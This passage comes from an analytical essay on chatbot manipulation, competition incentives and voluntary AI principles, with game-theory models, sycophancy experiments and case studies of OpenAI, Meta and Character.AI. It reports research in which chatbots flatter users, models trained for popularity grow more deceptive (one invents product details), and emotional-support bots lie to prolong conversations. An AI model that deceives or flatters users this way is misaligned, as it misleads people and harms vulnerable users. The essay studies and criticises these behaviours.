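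It is hard to show that principles have prevented a law. Australia is the closest example. In 2024 its government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but its national plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance. Worries about lost investment could explain that decision just as well. In the EU, binding legislation followed the expert group's guidelines.

### The case for them

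Principles are much quicker to write than laws. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system within a year of ChatGPT's release and revised the principles themselves six months later. The revision dealt with disinformation and with switching off faulty systems, but it left out manipulation, even though people had been forming attachments to companion apps for years and UNESCO had flagged companion chatbots in 2021.

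Principles also spread across borders more easily than laws do. Countries with very different legal systems can endorse the same short text, and the G7's call on minors gained support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea. This matters because a chatbot company in one country can serve teenagers in a hundred others. But governments' agreement on "autonomy" can hide a dispute about whether a companion app should be allowed to flirt with a 16-year-old. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, presents the call on minors as only a start in *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*, and will judge the leaders by whether they hold companies to account.

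The strongest argument for principles is that lawmakers reuse them. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, and it prohibits some kinds of the manipulation that the expert group had condemned five years earlier. Principles also gave officials, companies and campaigners a shared vocabulary before they had to agree on penalties. On this view, the 2019 texts should not be judged only by whether they restrained developers at the time. That is a reasonable defence of their historical role, but the laws came too late for users who were harmed while they were being written.

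The OECD also hoped that competition would restrain companies without the need for law. When it adopted its principles, it spoke of making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", so that companies would gain customers by behaving well. This would work only if users noticed manipulation and preferred chatbots without it, but in the experiment with unlabelled chatbots, just over half of the participants chose to stay with the sycophantic one.

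## Why competition may reward manipulative design, and the evidence against

Competition makes companies more trustworthy only if manipulation loses them more users or revenue than it brings in. Economic theory allows for either result, and the results of experiments on what users prefer seem to conflict. The outcome depends largely on how chatbot companies earn money and how easily their users can leave.

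### Who competes, and for what

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, of whom 100 million paid for a subscription, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). The other 1.1 billion use it free, and OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every reply. Advertising covers some of this expense. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ads were earning $3 billion a year on an annualized basis after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays. At the higher rate, ads bring in less than $3 a year for each non-paying user and about 6 per cent of OpenAI's revenue.

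Each source of revenue rewards different behaviour. With advertising, every extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. A flat monthly subscription brings in the same money however much the subscriber uses the chatbot, and heavier users cost more to serve. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore needs people to renew more than it needs them to talk for hours, although people who feel attached to a chatbot are probably more likely to renew. Free users who see no ads cost the company money until they subscribe. Companion apps that sell extras during the conversation have the strongest reason to prolong it.

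Investors add pressure. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI's revenue had stayed at about $50 billion a year for two months, some 20 per cent below its internal target. The company expected to use up $45 billion in cash during 2026 and planned to sell shares to the public in 2027. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. It still reportedly held $130 billion, enough to last nearly three years at $45 billion a year.

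In early December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's main measure would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). This measure gives revenue less weight the later it arrives. Brockman also asked that most projects aim at short horizons, such as six months, and told staff to resist pressures that get in the way of the company's mission.

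The change could increase or reduce manipulation. Staff who no longer have to raise the weekly user count have less reason to make ChatGPT hard to leave, and much of the new revenue may come from businesses. But if a feature raises sales now and damages trust two years later, a measure that discounts future results gives less weight to the damage, and a six-month project may end before the damage appears.

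Estimates of market share depend on what the analysts count. Fortune (2026) reports the research firm Apptopia's figures for apps. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* and Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* report estimates from another firm, Sensor Tower. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses visits to the websites of the seven largest chatbots.

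| Measure | ChatGPT | Google's Gemini | Anthropic's Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps, January 2025 (Apptopia) | 69.1% | 14.7% | – |
| Apps, early 2026 (Apptopia) | 45.3% | 25.2% | – |
| AI assistants, May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web visits, October 2026 (Similarweb) | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The total is just over 3,000 for the May figures and nearly 4,000 for the October ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Yet the leader lost about a third of its app share in roughly a year, which suggests that its users had alternatives.

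Someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets can switch chatbots easily. Most have a free version, and Sensor Tower found that people are increasingly willing to move between them. Switching is much harder for someone whose companion chatbot has stored two years of shared history. Some companies can also gain users without making their chatbots better or less manipulative, because they can add them to products people already use. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* notes that Google has built Gemini into its search engine, email and phones, while Meta has put its assistant into Facebook and Instagram.

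### Pressure from rivals and the power of a dominant firm

Fear of losing users to a rival can push even a reluctant company to copy a manipulative tactic that works. A dominant company faces less of this pressure and can more easily afford to give up some profit, but it may exploit its users because it knows they have no good alternative.

The remedies for these problems can conflict. Helping new companies enter the market gives a dominant firm's users alternatives, but it may also leave more companies short of money and competing for the same users' attention.

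Someone in love with a particular companion chatbot cannot get it from another company, so its maker has something like a monopoly over that person even in a market with dozens of apps. A right to export a companion's memories and personality would weaken this hold, but it would also make it easier to carry a delusion from one chatbot to another, which some users already do by pasting in saved text.

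### A game between two companies

A simple game shows how rivalry could lead two companies to manipulate users even if both would rather not. Companies A and B each choose between restraint and maximising engagement by any means that works, including manipulation. The made-up figures below are profits, with A's first.

| | B shows restraint | B maximises engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
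| **A maximises engagement** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A earns 8 by maximising and 6 by holding back. If B maximises, A earns 3 by maximising and 2 by holding back. Whatever B does, A earns more by maximising, and the same is true for B. So both maximise and earn 3 each, though they would have earned 6 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not solve it, because each company would still earn more by breaking the promise.

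A penalty can solve this problem if the expected penalty, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is large enough. A company that maximises while its rival holds back earns 8 minus the expected penalty, so once that exceeds 2 it would do better to hold back and earn 6. If its rival is also maximising, an expected penalty above 1 is enough. Above 2, restraint is therefore each company's best choice whatever the other does, and both earn 6 without paying anything. Between 1 and 2, each company would rather do the opposite of its rival, so one could settle into restraint while the other went on maximising. Weaker enforcement requires a larger penalty. If a company expects to pay for only one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 for the expected penalty to exceed 2.

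Companies also compete repeatedly. Suppose each would respond to a breach by maximising from then on. The first company to maximise would gain 2 once and lose 3 in every later period, so it would have no financial reason to do so if it valued profit in the next period at least 40 per cent as much as profit now. But this works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, and manipulation takes place in private conversations.

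The result also changes if maximising annoys some users enough that they leave. Suppose a company that maximises alone therefore earns only 5, and the other figures stay the same. If B shows restraint, A now earns more by doing the same (6) than by maximising (5), so mutual restraint is stable. But if B maximises, A still earns more by maximising (3) than by showing restraint (2), so mutual maximising is stable too. This is a stag hunt, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these figures, a company expects to earn more from restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint.

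Voluntary principles have a real chance of working in a stag hunt, because a company that believes its rival's promise has no reason to break its own. An expected penalty of just over 1 would remove the bad outcome. Public loyalty could also remove it. If loyalty let the restrained company earn more than 3 while its rival maximised, restraint would always be the better choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team can go faster by neglecting safety, and the winner takes everything unless there is a disaster. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about one another's progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take risks. Chatbot companies are under less pressure because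 they can share a market. But their incentives are worse in another way, because the harm from manipulation falls mainly on users, whereas a disaster in the race would also hurt the team that caused it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem. It argues that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain more from cooperating, lose less if a rival cheats, gain less from cheating and lose more if everyone cheats. Cutting the lone maximiser's profit from 8 to 5 reduces the gain from cheating. Experiments are needed to show how far real users reduce that gain.

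### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, voters and readers. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while simulating people with 20 different personalities. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of the simulated people chose. Another also taught it to predict what each of them thought of the two versions. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

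The trained models usually became more popular. With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's in about 56 per cent of simulated comparisons. Real people chose them 520 times out of 925, which is also 56 per cent. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content, with these results for the second method:

| Share of messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
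|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in news posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraged unsafe behaviour in news posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, though most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's disinformation in news posts fell. In one sales pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou's summary reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise is a relative increase, from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent in the table.

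The deception may also have done little to win customers. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its pitches won only 50.5 per cent of comparisons, hardly better than chance. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of rivalry, since a monopolist that trained its model on sales figures could get the same result. It supports the narrower claim that a company can make a model somewhat more deceptive by training it to be chosen, without wanting or noticing the change.

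### What users prefer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that users like the behaviour that misleads them. The 11 leading models it tested endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people who gave advice online. In a set of personal disputes where Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

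In one of three experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Half used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as leading products do, and half used a non-sycophantic one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. According to the preprint (2025), they rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality. The researchers conclude that companies face "perverse incentives", because sycophancy drives engagement as well as harm. However, the researchers asked participants whether they would use the chatbot again and did not observe whether they did.

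Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They gave each of about 1,500 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed some decisions with an ordinary chatbot and others with a chatbot whose instructions made it more sycophantic, for up to four minutes each, and made the rest without a chatbot.

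The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the way the user was leaning. Yet the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, when taking the chatbot's considerations at face value should have pushed them further apart. On questions with a correct answer, people also became slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82 per cent expected the opposite.

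One explanation is that the chatbot still supplied useful facts and some opposing arguments, and that users discounted its flattery. The more sycophantic version, in which 77 per cent of considerations favoured the user's view, removed nearly all of the benefit of the advice but did not leave people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

Users also rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, although this difference was only marginally significant. By comparison, using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised demand by about 5 percentage points. A company that wanted more users would have done better to improve its model than to make it more sycophantic.

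Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the view the user leaned towards than against it, but this imbalance showed no upward trend among models released since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces are not pushing companies towards greater sycophancy.

### How both findings can be right

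Cheng and colleagues compared roughly today's level of sycophancy with none, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared today's level with more. Users may prefer some flattery to none but dislike a great deal of it, just as moderately warm chatbots created the most attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If so, companies would raise sycophancy to the level users like best and then stop. One would then expect a flat trend, even if that level were unsafe.

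The topics differed too. A person who wants to invest well gains from hearing the other side, but a person who has just quarrelled with a sister may want to hear that the sister was wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity is at stake. After each chat, their participants also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. This choice had a small chance of being carried out, which makes it better evidence of demand than a stated intention to return, though participants had spent only a few minutes with each chatbot.

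On this evidence, the market for general assistants looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, at least for flattery beyond today's level. The same may not be true of companion apps, which neither study tested, or of subtler tactics that users tolerate, such as replying to a goodbye with "one more thing".

### What averages leave out

Average demand for a chatbot can fall even as a few users' demand rises sharply. Suppose a more sycophantic chatbot makes 98 per cent of users 2 percentage points less likely to choose it again and the other 2 per cent 20 points more likely. Average demand falls by about 1.6 points, close to the fall Conlon and Schwardmann measured. A company that had to offer everyone the same chatbot would reject the change, but one that could adjust the chatbot to each user would gain by making the change only for the 2 per cent, who may be the people it harms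 most. Simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that training could produce such selective behaviour without anyone planning it.

Limited evidence suggests that people differ in this way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people who used AI less than once a week benefited less from the chatbot's advice, perhaps because they were less used to discounting its flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' comments about sycophancy. Some users, once they noticed it, talked to the chatbot only about practical tasks. Another wrote that "out of loneliness, you begin accepting it". If sceptical people withdraw while lonely people stay, the company will learn from the ratings of users who are more tolerant of sycophancy than those who left.

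### A model of profitable lies

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses game theory to analyze when a company gains by having an emotional support chatbot lie. The user is either in a bad state and needs support, or in a good state and does not. The chatbot can tell which state the user is in, but the user cannot. The user will keep talking only if a bad state seems likely enough, while the company wants the conversation to continue in either case. The company decides in advance how often the chatbot will lie, and the user knows this policy.

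Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of being in a bad state and will talk to the chatbot only if that chance is at least 50 per cent. Without any message, the user leaves. The developer's best policy is to have the chatbot always tell the truth to users in a bad state, and to tell 43 per cent of users in a good state that they are in a bad one. Out of 100 users, 30 are then told truthfully that they are in a bad state and 30 are told so falsely. Anyone who gets this message is 50 per cent likely to be in a bad state, just enough to keep them talking, so engagement rises from zero to 60 per cent. If the chatbot lied more often, that likelihood would fall below 50 per cent and users would leave.

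In this example, the user's expected benefit is 0.35 on the model's scale whether the chatbot lies or gives no information. An honest chatbot would raise it to 0.50, because users would talk when they needed to and leave when they did not. Pahuja and colleagues emphasise that the lies leave the expected benefit unchanged, but their conclusion that deception need not harm users depends on comparing lies with no information.

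The developer gains less from lying to people who are harder to persuade. If users talk only when they believe there is at least a 60 per cent chance that they are in a bad state, the share of users in a good state who hear a lie falls from 43 to 29 per cent. In an extended version of the model, users also have some sense of their own state, and the share falls to 11 per cent if that sense is right 80 per cent of the time. The people most exposed to profitable lies are therefore those who are easily persuaded and judge their own condition poorly, which may describe many users in a mental health crisis.

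The game has no rival company, so a monopolist would have the same reason to lie. The model also leaves out what happens when users discover a lie. An honest competitor could win those users over, but only if they could tell which chatbot was honest.

### Reputation, business customers and liability

A chatbot company with a bad reputation can lose customers quickly. Many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of Defense in February 2026, according to Nation Thailand. Forlini attributes OpenAI's stalled revenue at the end of the year partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Public complaints also helped expose the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Customers could see what they disliked in each case. Manipulation is harder to punish because it happens in private, and people who enjoy a flattering reply may not regard it as a fault.

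A company can even end up making its chatbot sycophantic by trying to look reliable. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that advertises its chatbot as highly accurate, although it is less accurate on the subject a particular user asks about. The user cannot tell how accurate it is on that subject but can check some answers against other sources. In this model, the company gets no direct reward when the chatbot agrees with the user.

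If the user checks all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, because well-informed sources tend to give bolder answers. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company gains by moving some answers towards what she already believes, because she is less likely to check them and a check tends to expose a weaker chatbot. Someone convinced that fasting works would hear that the evidence is encouraging, and a sceptic would hear that it is weak. In this theoretical model, complete truthfulness is never the company's best policy, whatever the user's habits of checking. The result is only theoretical, but it undermines the hope that competing on reliability must make chatbots honest.

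Business customers are a stronger check in some markets. An employer that pays for a coding or research assistant wants correct work and has no interest in keeping staff in conversation. It can also test several models on its own tasks before signing a contract. Forlini describes Anthropic as especially successful with such customers, and OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026. As this revenue grows, developers have more to lose from a model that tells people what they want to hear.

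However, the benefit may not reach vulnerable users. A company can sell a strict model to businesses and offer a more agreeable one to consumers. Some business customers also want to influence the people who use their chatbots. A shop, for example, may prefer the sales assistant that sells more. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

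Liability changes developers' incentives most directly, because it makes manipulation less profitable. It need not depend on whether users notice or complain, since a regulator can sue on behalf of people who do neither. But the expected penalty may be small if harm is hard to prove, and a company that plans six months ahead gives little weight to a payment due years later. A company without money may be unable to pay at all, a risk shown by Character.AI's bankruptcy.

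### Asking rivals to follow

A company that has to change its products has good reason to want its competitors to do the same. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement. The measures applied only to Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI made a similar appeal in October, after at least eight US states sued it over harm to children and adults.

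The prisoner's dilemma explains the appeal of common rules. Suppose companies A and B each earn 3 when neither faces a penalty. If A alone faces an expected penalty of 3, it does best to show restraint while B goes on maximising, so A earns 2 and B earns 8. If both face the penalty, both show restraint and earn 6. A therefore gains 4 when the rule extends to B, while B loses 2 and can be expected to resist. A rule that bound both companies from the start would have doubled their profits.

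Common rules can also benefit large companies, because age checks and safety teams cost a start-up far more, relative to its revenue, than they cost Meta or OpenAI. A rule that protects children may therefore also protect the leading firms from new competitors. This concern justifies examining how such rules are written, but it is a weak argument for leaving children without them.

A company also risks much less by urging rivals to behave well than by supporting a law that could penalise it. If the market is a stag hunt, an appeal might be enough, because rivals would willingly behave well once they believed that others would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would ignore the appeal, and only a rule with an expected penalty greater than the gain from manipulation would change their behaviour.

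## What developers did with the principles

The companies that signed the White House commitments never had to report whether they kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out from the companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders probe its models for faults. Each of the 16 signatories earned a point for every indicator its documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

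OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent), while Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, earned four (13.3 per cent). The average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent there, though another passage of the paper gives 22.9, which does not match the individual scores it reports. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report faults, averaging 34.4 per cent.

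Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-made sound and images, partly because those that make neither got full marks automatically. Any constructive step earned the point for "protecting children". Meta got it by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. None of the 30 indicators mentions manipulation.

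A score based on disclosure can be too low for a company that protects users well but publishes nothing about it, and too high for one that publishes a good policy and ignores it. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because they include no comparison with what the same companies would have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, in enough detail for outsiders to check.

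### Independent safety ratings

Outside reviewers can also consider how products behave. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 2026, and one set of grades covers harms that AI systems are already causing. Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on media and technology, rates chatbots by their risk to children. The table combines those harm grades with ratings listed by the group's *Youth AI Safety Institute*, which tests AI products.

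| Company | Grade for current harms (Future of Life Institute) | Risk to children (Common Sense Media) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Claude: moderate |
| OpenAI | C | ChatGPT 5: high |
| Google | C | Gemini with teen protections: high |
| Meta | D- | Meta AI: unacceptable |
| xAI | F | Grok: unacceptable |

The two rankings agree closely, but the Future of Life Institute's grade is only a rough guide to manipulation. It combines nine indicators, including watermarks, privacy and military use. The indicator most relevant to manipulation is each company's record of serious incidents. Reviewers marked OpenAI and Google down partly because of lawsuits over suicides and self-harm, though the claims in those lawsuits are allegations until a court decides them. The reviewers also warned that companies with strong test scores had still released products that did serious harm.

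A chatbot with a better rating can still be an unsafe counsellor. In November 2025 Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. It acknowledged that companies had improved suicide prevention, but found that the chatbots missed warning signs of conditions including eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) saw this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The pledges concern severe risks, not flattery or attachment, but their weakening suggests that other promises companies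 can rewrite may also weaken if rivals do not match them.

### What developers now write about manipulation

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says the models must not pursue their own agenda by steering users, and it treats sycophancy as a fault. The rules for users under 18 are stricter. The model should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a teenager, claim to be conscious, or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic.

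Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train Claude, covers manipulation in more general terms. Under it, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Claude should also not encourage reliance that a person would reject on reflection. Businesses can adjust much of Claude's behaviour in their products, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, so the constitution gives much less guidance than the Model Spec on how to treat teenagers.

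Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has set a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A chatbot that made thousands of lonely users feel guilty for logging off might never reach it. Meta has expanded its testing for severe risks, but the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta left out manipulation.

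OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are much closer to engineering instructions than "respect autonomy" is. Outsiders can test some of them, for example by checking whether ChatGPT tells a 13-year-old that it has feelings for them. But the companies still interpret their own rules, and a published rule is only evidence of what a company intends.

### Meta's internal chatbot rules

Companies also have rules they do not publish. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what its chatbots could do. The document permitted them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist. This was therefore a written decision by people whose job included protecting users, which is harder to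 excuse than unexpected behaviour by a model.

Reuters found no rule against a chatbot claiming to be a real person, as the Meta persona had done with the 76-year-old man who died on his way to meet it. People familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions were making the chatbots boring.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. A US senator opened an investigation the next day. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls. Wang and colleagues could not have considered rules like those in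 the document, because they looked only at what companies had chosen to publish.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, and by the summer it also knew that some users were deeply attached to the model. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested, many saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

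OpenAI later said that these users had wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It kept the model for another six months, gave newer models adjustable personalities, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

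Restoring the model can be defended, because removing it abruptly had hurt people and most of those who wanted it back were probably in no danger. The way OpenAI restored it is harder to defend, because the people most attached to the model had to pay to keep it and got no fixed end date until about two weeks before it disappeared. The company could have announced an end date at once and helped users leave.

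### OpenAI's growth target and its plans for adult content

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by how much time people spent using it, but did track whether they came back. According to the New York Times, the head of ChatGPT declared a "code orange" two months later. He told staff that competition had never been stronger and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The company set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

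This did not strictly break the August promise, because people who return every day may find the product useful. But a team under pressure to raise daily use has a reason to restore the warmth that made the earlier version popular. In December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, he wanted staff to make better use of signals from users, the kind of data OpenAI had partly blamed for the sycophantic update in April.

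In October, Altman had also announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health but had since reduced the serious problems, and he described the change as treating adults like adults. That is a fair application of autonomy, but adults can be vulnerable too, and OpenAI's estimates that month suggested that more than a million people a week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

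The plan also depended on reliably telling adults from minors. OpenAI missed its December date, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had put the feature on hold indefinitely. Caution, bad publicity and a wish to focus on other products could all have contributed, so the delay is weak evidence that a principle restrained OpenAI.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

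Character.AI gave up more than the other companies. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them on 25 November. Those users could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. Families had also been suing it for a year over harm to their children.

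The company said minors were less than a tenth of its users, so it lost less from the ban than an app for teenagers would have. Even so, the ban removed the product's main attraction for all minors, while Meta and OpenAI at first only adjusted their products. The company phased the ban in over a month, which gave teenagers attached to its chatbots some time to adapt. The ban could work only as well as the company's age checks, and a determined teenager could move to a less careful app.

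### ChatGPT for Teens and age prediction

OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT and added safeguards for them. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and age prediction in January 2026. In August 2026 it combined these with new features in ChatGPT for Teens, a set of rules and settings for users aged 13 to 17. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised break reminders, more alerts for parents and a chatbot that would not "encourage emotional dependence".

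The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports on tests with more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. Several protections worked. ChatGPT consistently refused sexual roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for extreme dieting. It also refused to help a girl hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. The institute still rated the product an unacceptable risk and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, so it has little obvious reason to judge them harshly.

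These protections help only if OpenAI recognises that a user is a teenager. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote like young adolescents for seven days, in more than 160 chats about topics like school lockers and summer camps. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that it deliberately combines several signals instead of trusting a stated age, and can take up to two weeks to decide. By that standard, the test was too short. Caution has advantages, since an adult who jokes about being 13 should not have to produce a passport. But *OpenAI Developing Teen Version of ChatGPT with Parental Controls* (Waters, 2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI planned to give people the teen version whenever it could not confidently tell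 that they were adults. Now, while it decides, OpenAI gives them extra protections that are weaker than the teen version's, so a 13-year-old in a crisis could have only those for two weeks.

### Alerts for parents

A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI detects signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder. To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as four teenagers in crisis. They talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour, but no parent received an alert.

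Older accounts, on which testers had discussed such subjects for weeks, produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within an hour. A parent can't learn much from this about how often the system works, but an alert three days late could be useless.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history more than on how serious a message is. OpenAI said instead that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and that much of the testing took place before then. Both explanations fit the difference between new and old accounts, because the old accounts had also been linked for weeks. Results from new accounts linked for more than three hours could show which explanation is right. The institute stands by its conclusion and says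 it had some of these accounts, but it does not say how many.

Even if OpenAI is right, its instructions were a problem because the help page did not mention the three-hour delay until after the institute's tests. A mother who linked the accounts because she was worried about her son that evening would have assumed the alerts were already on.

More alerts would also mean more false alarms, which could lead parents to ignore the alerts. But the institute found that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Doing the same would be expensive for a company with a billion users.

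### Breaks and attachment

In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw only two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than total time on ChatGPT, so a teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could talk all night without seeing one. Parents can also set Quiet Hours, during which the app shuts down, but a teenager can get around them by changing the device's time zone.

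ChatGPT also interrupted some conversations with requests for feedback that would benefit the company. When a tester described four days without sleep and hearing voices, it displayed two replies and a request to choose the preferred one, to help test a new version. A person in that state is a poor judge of which reply is better for them, and their choice could help to train the next model. In another conversation, about disordered eating, a request for an App Store rating appeared after an hour.

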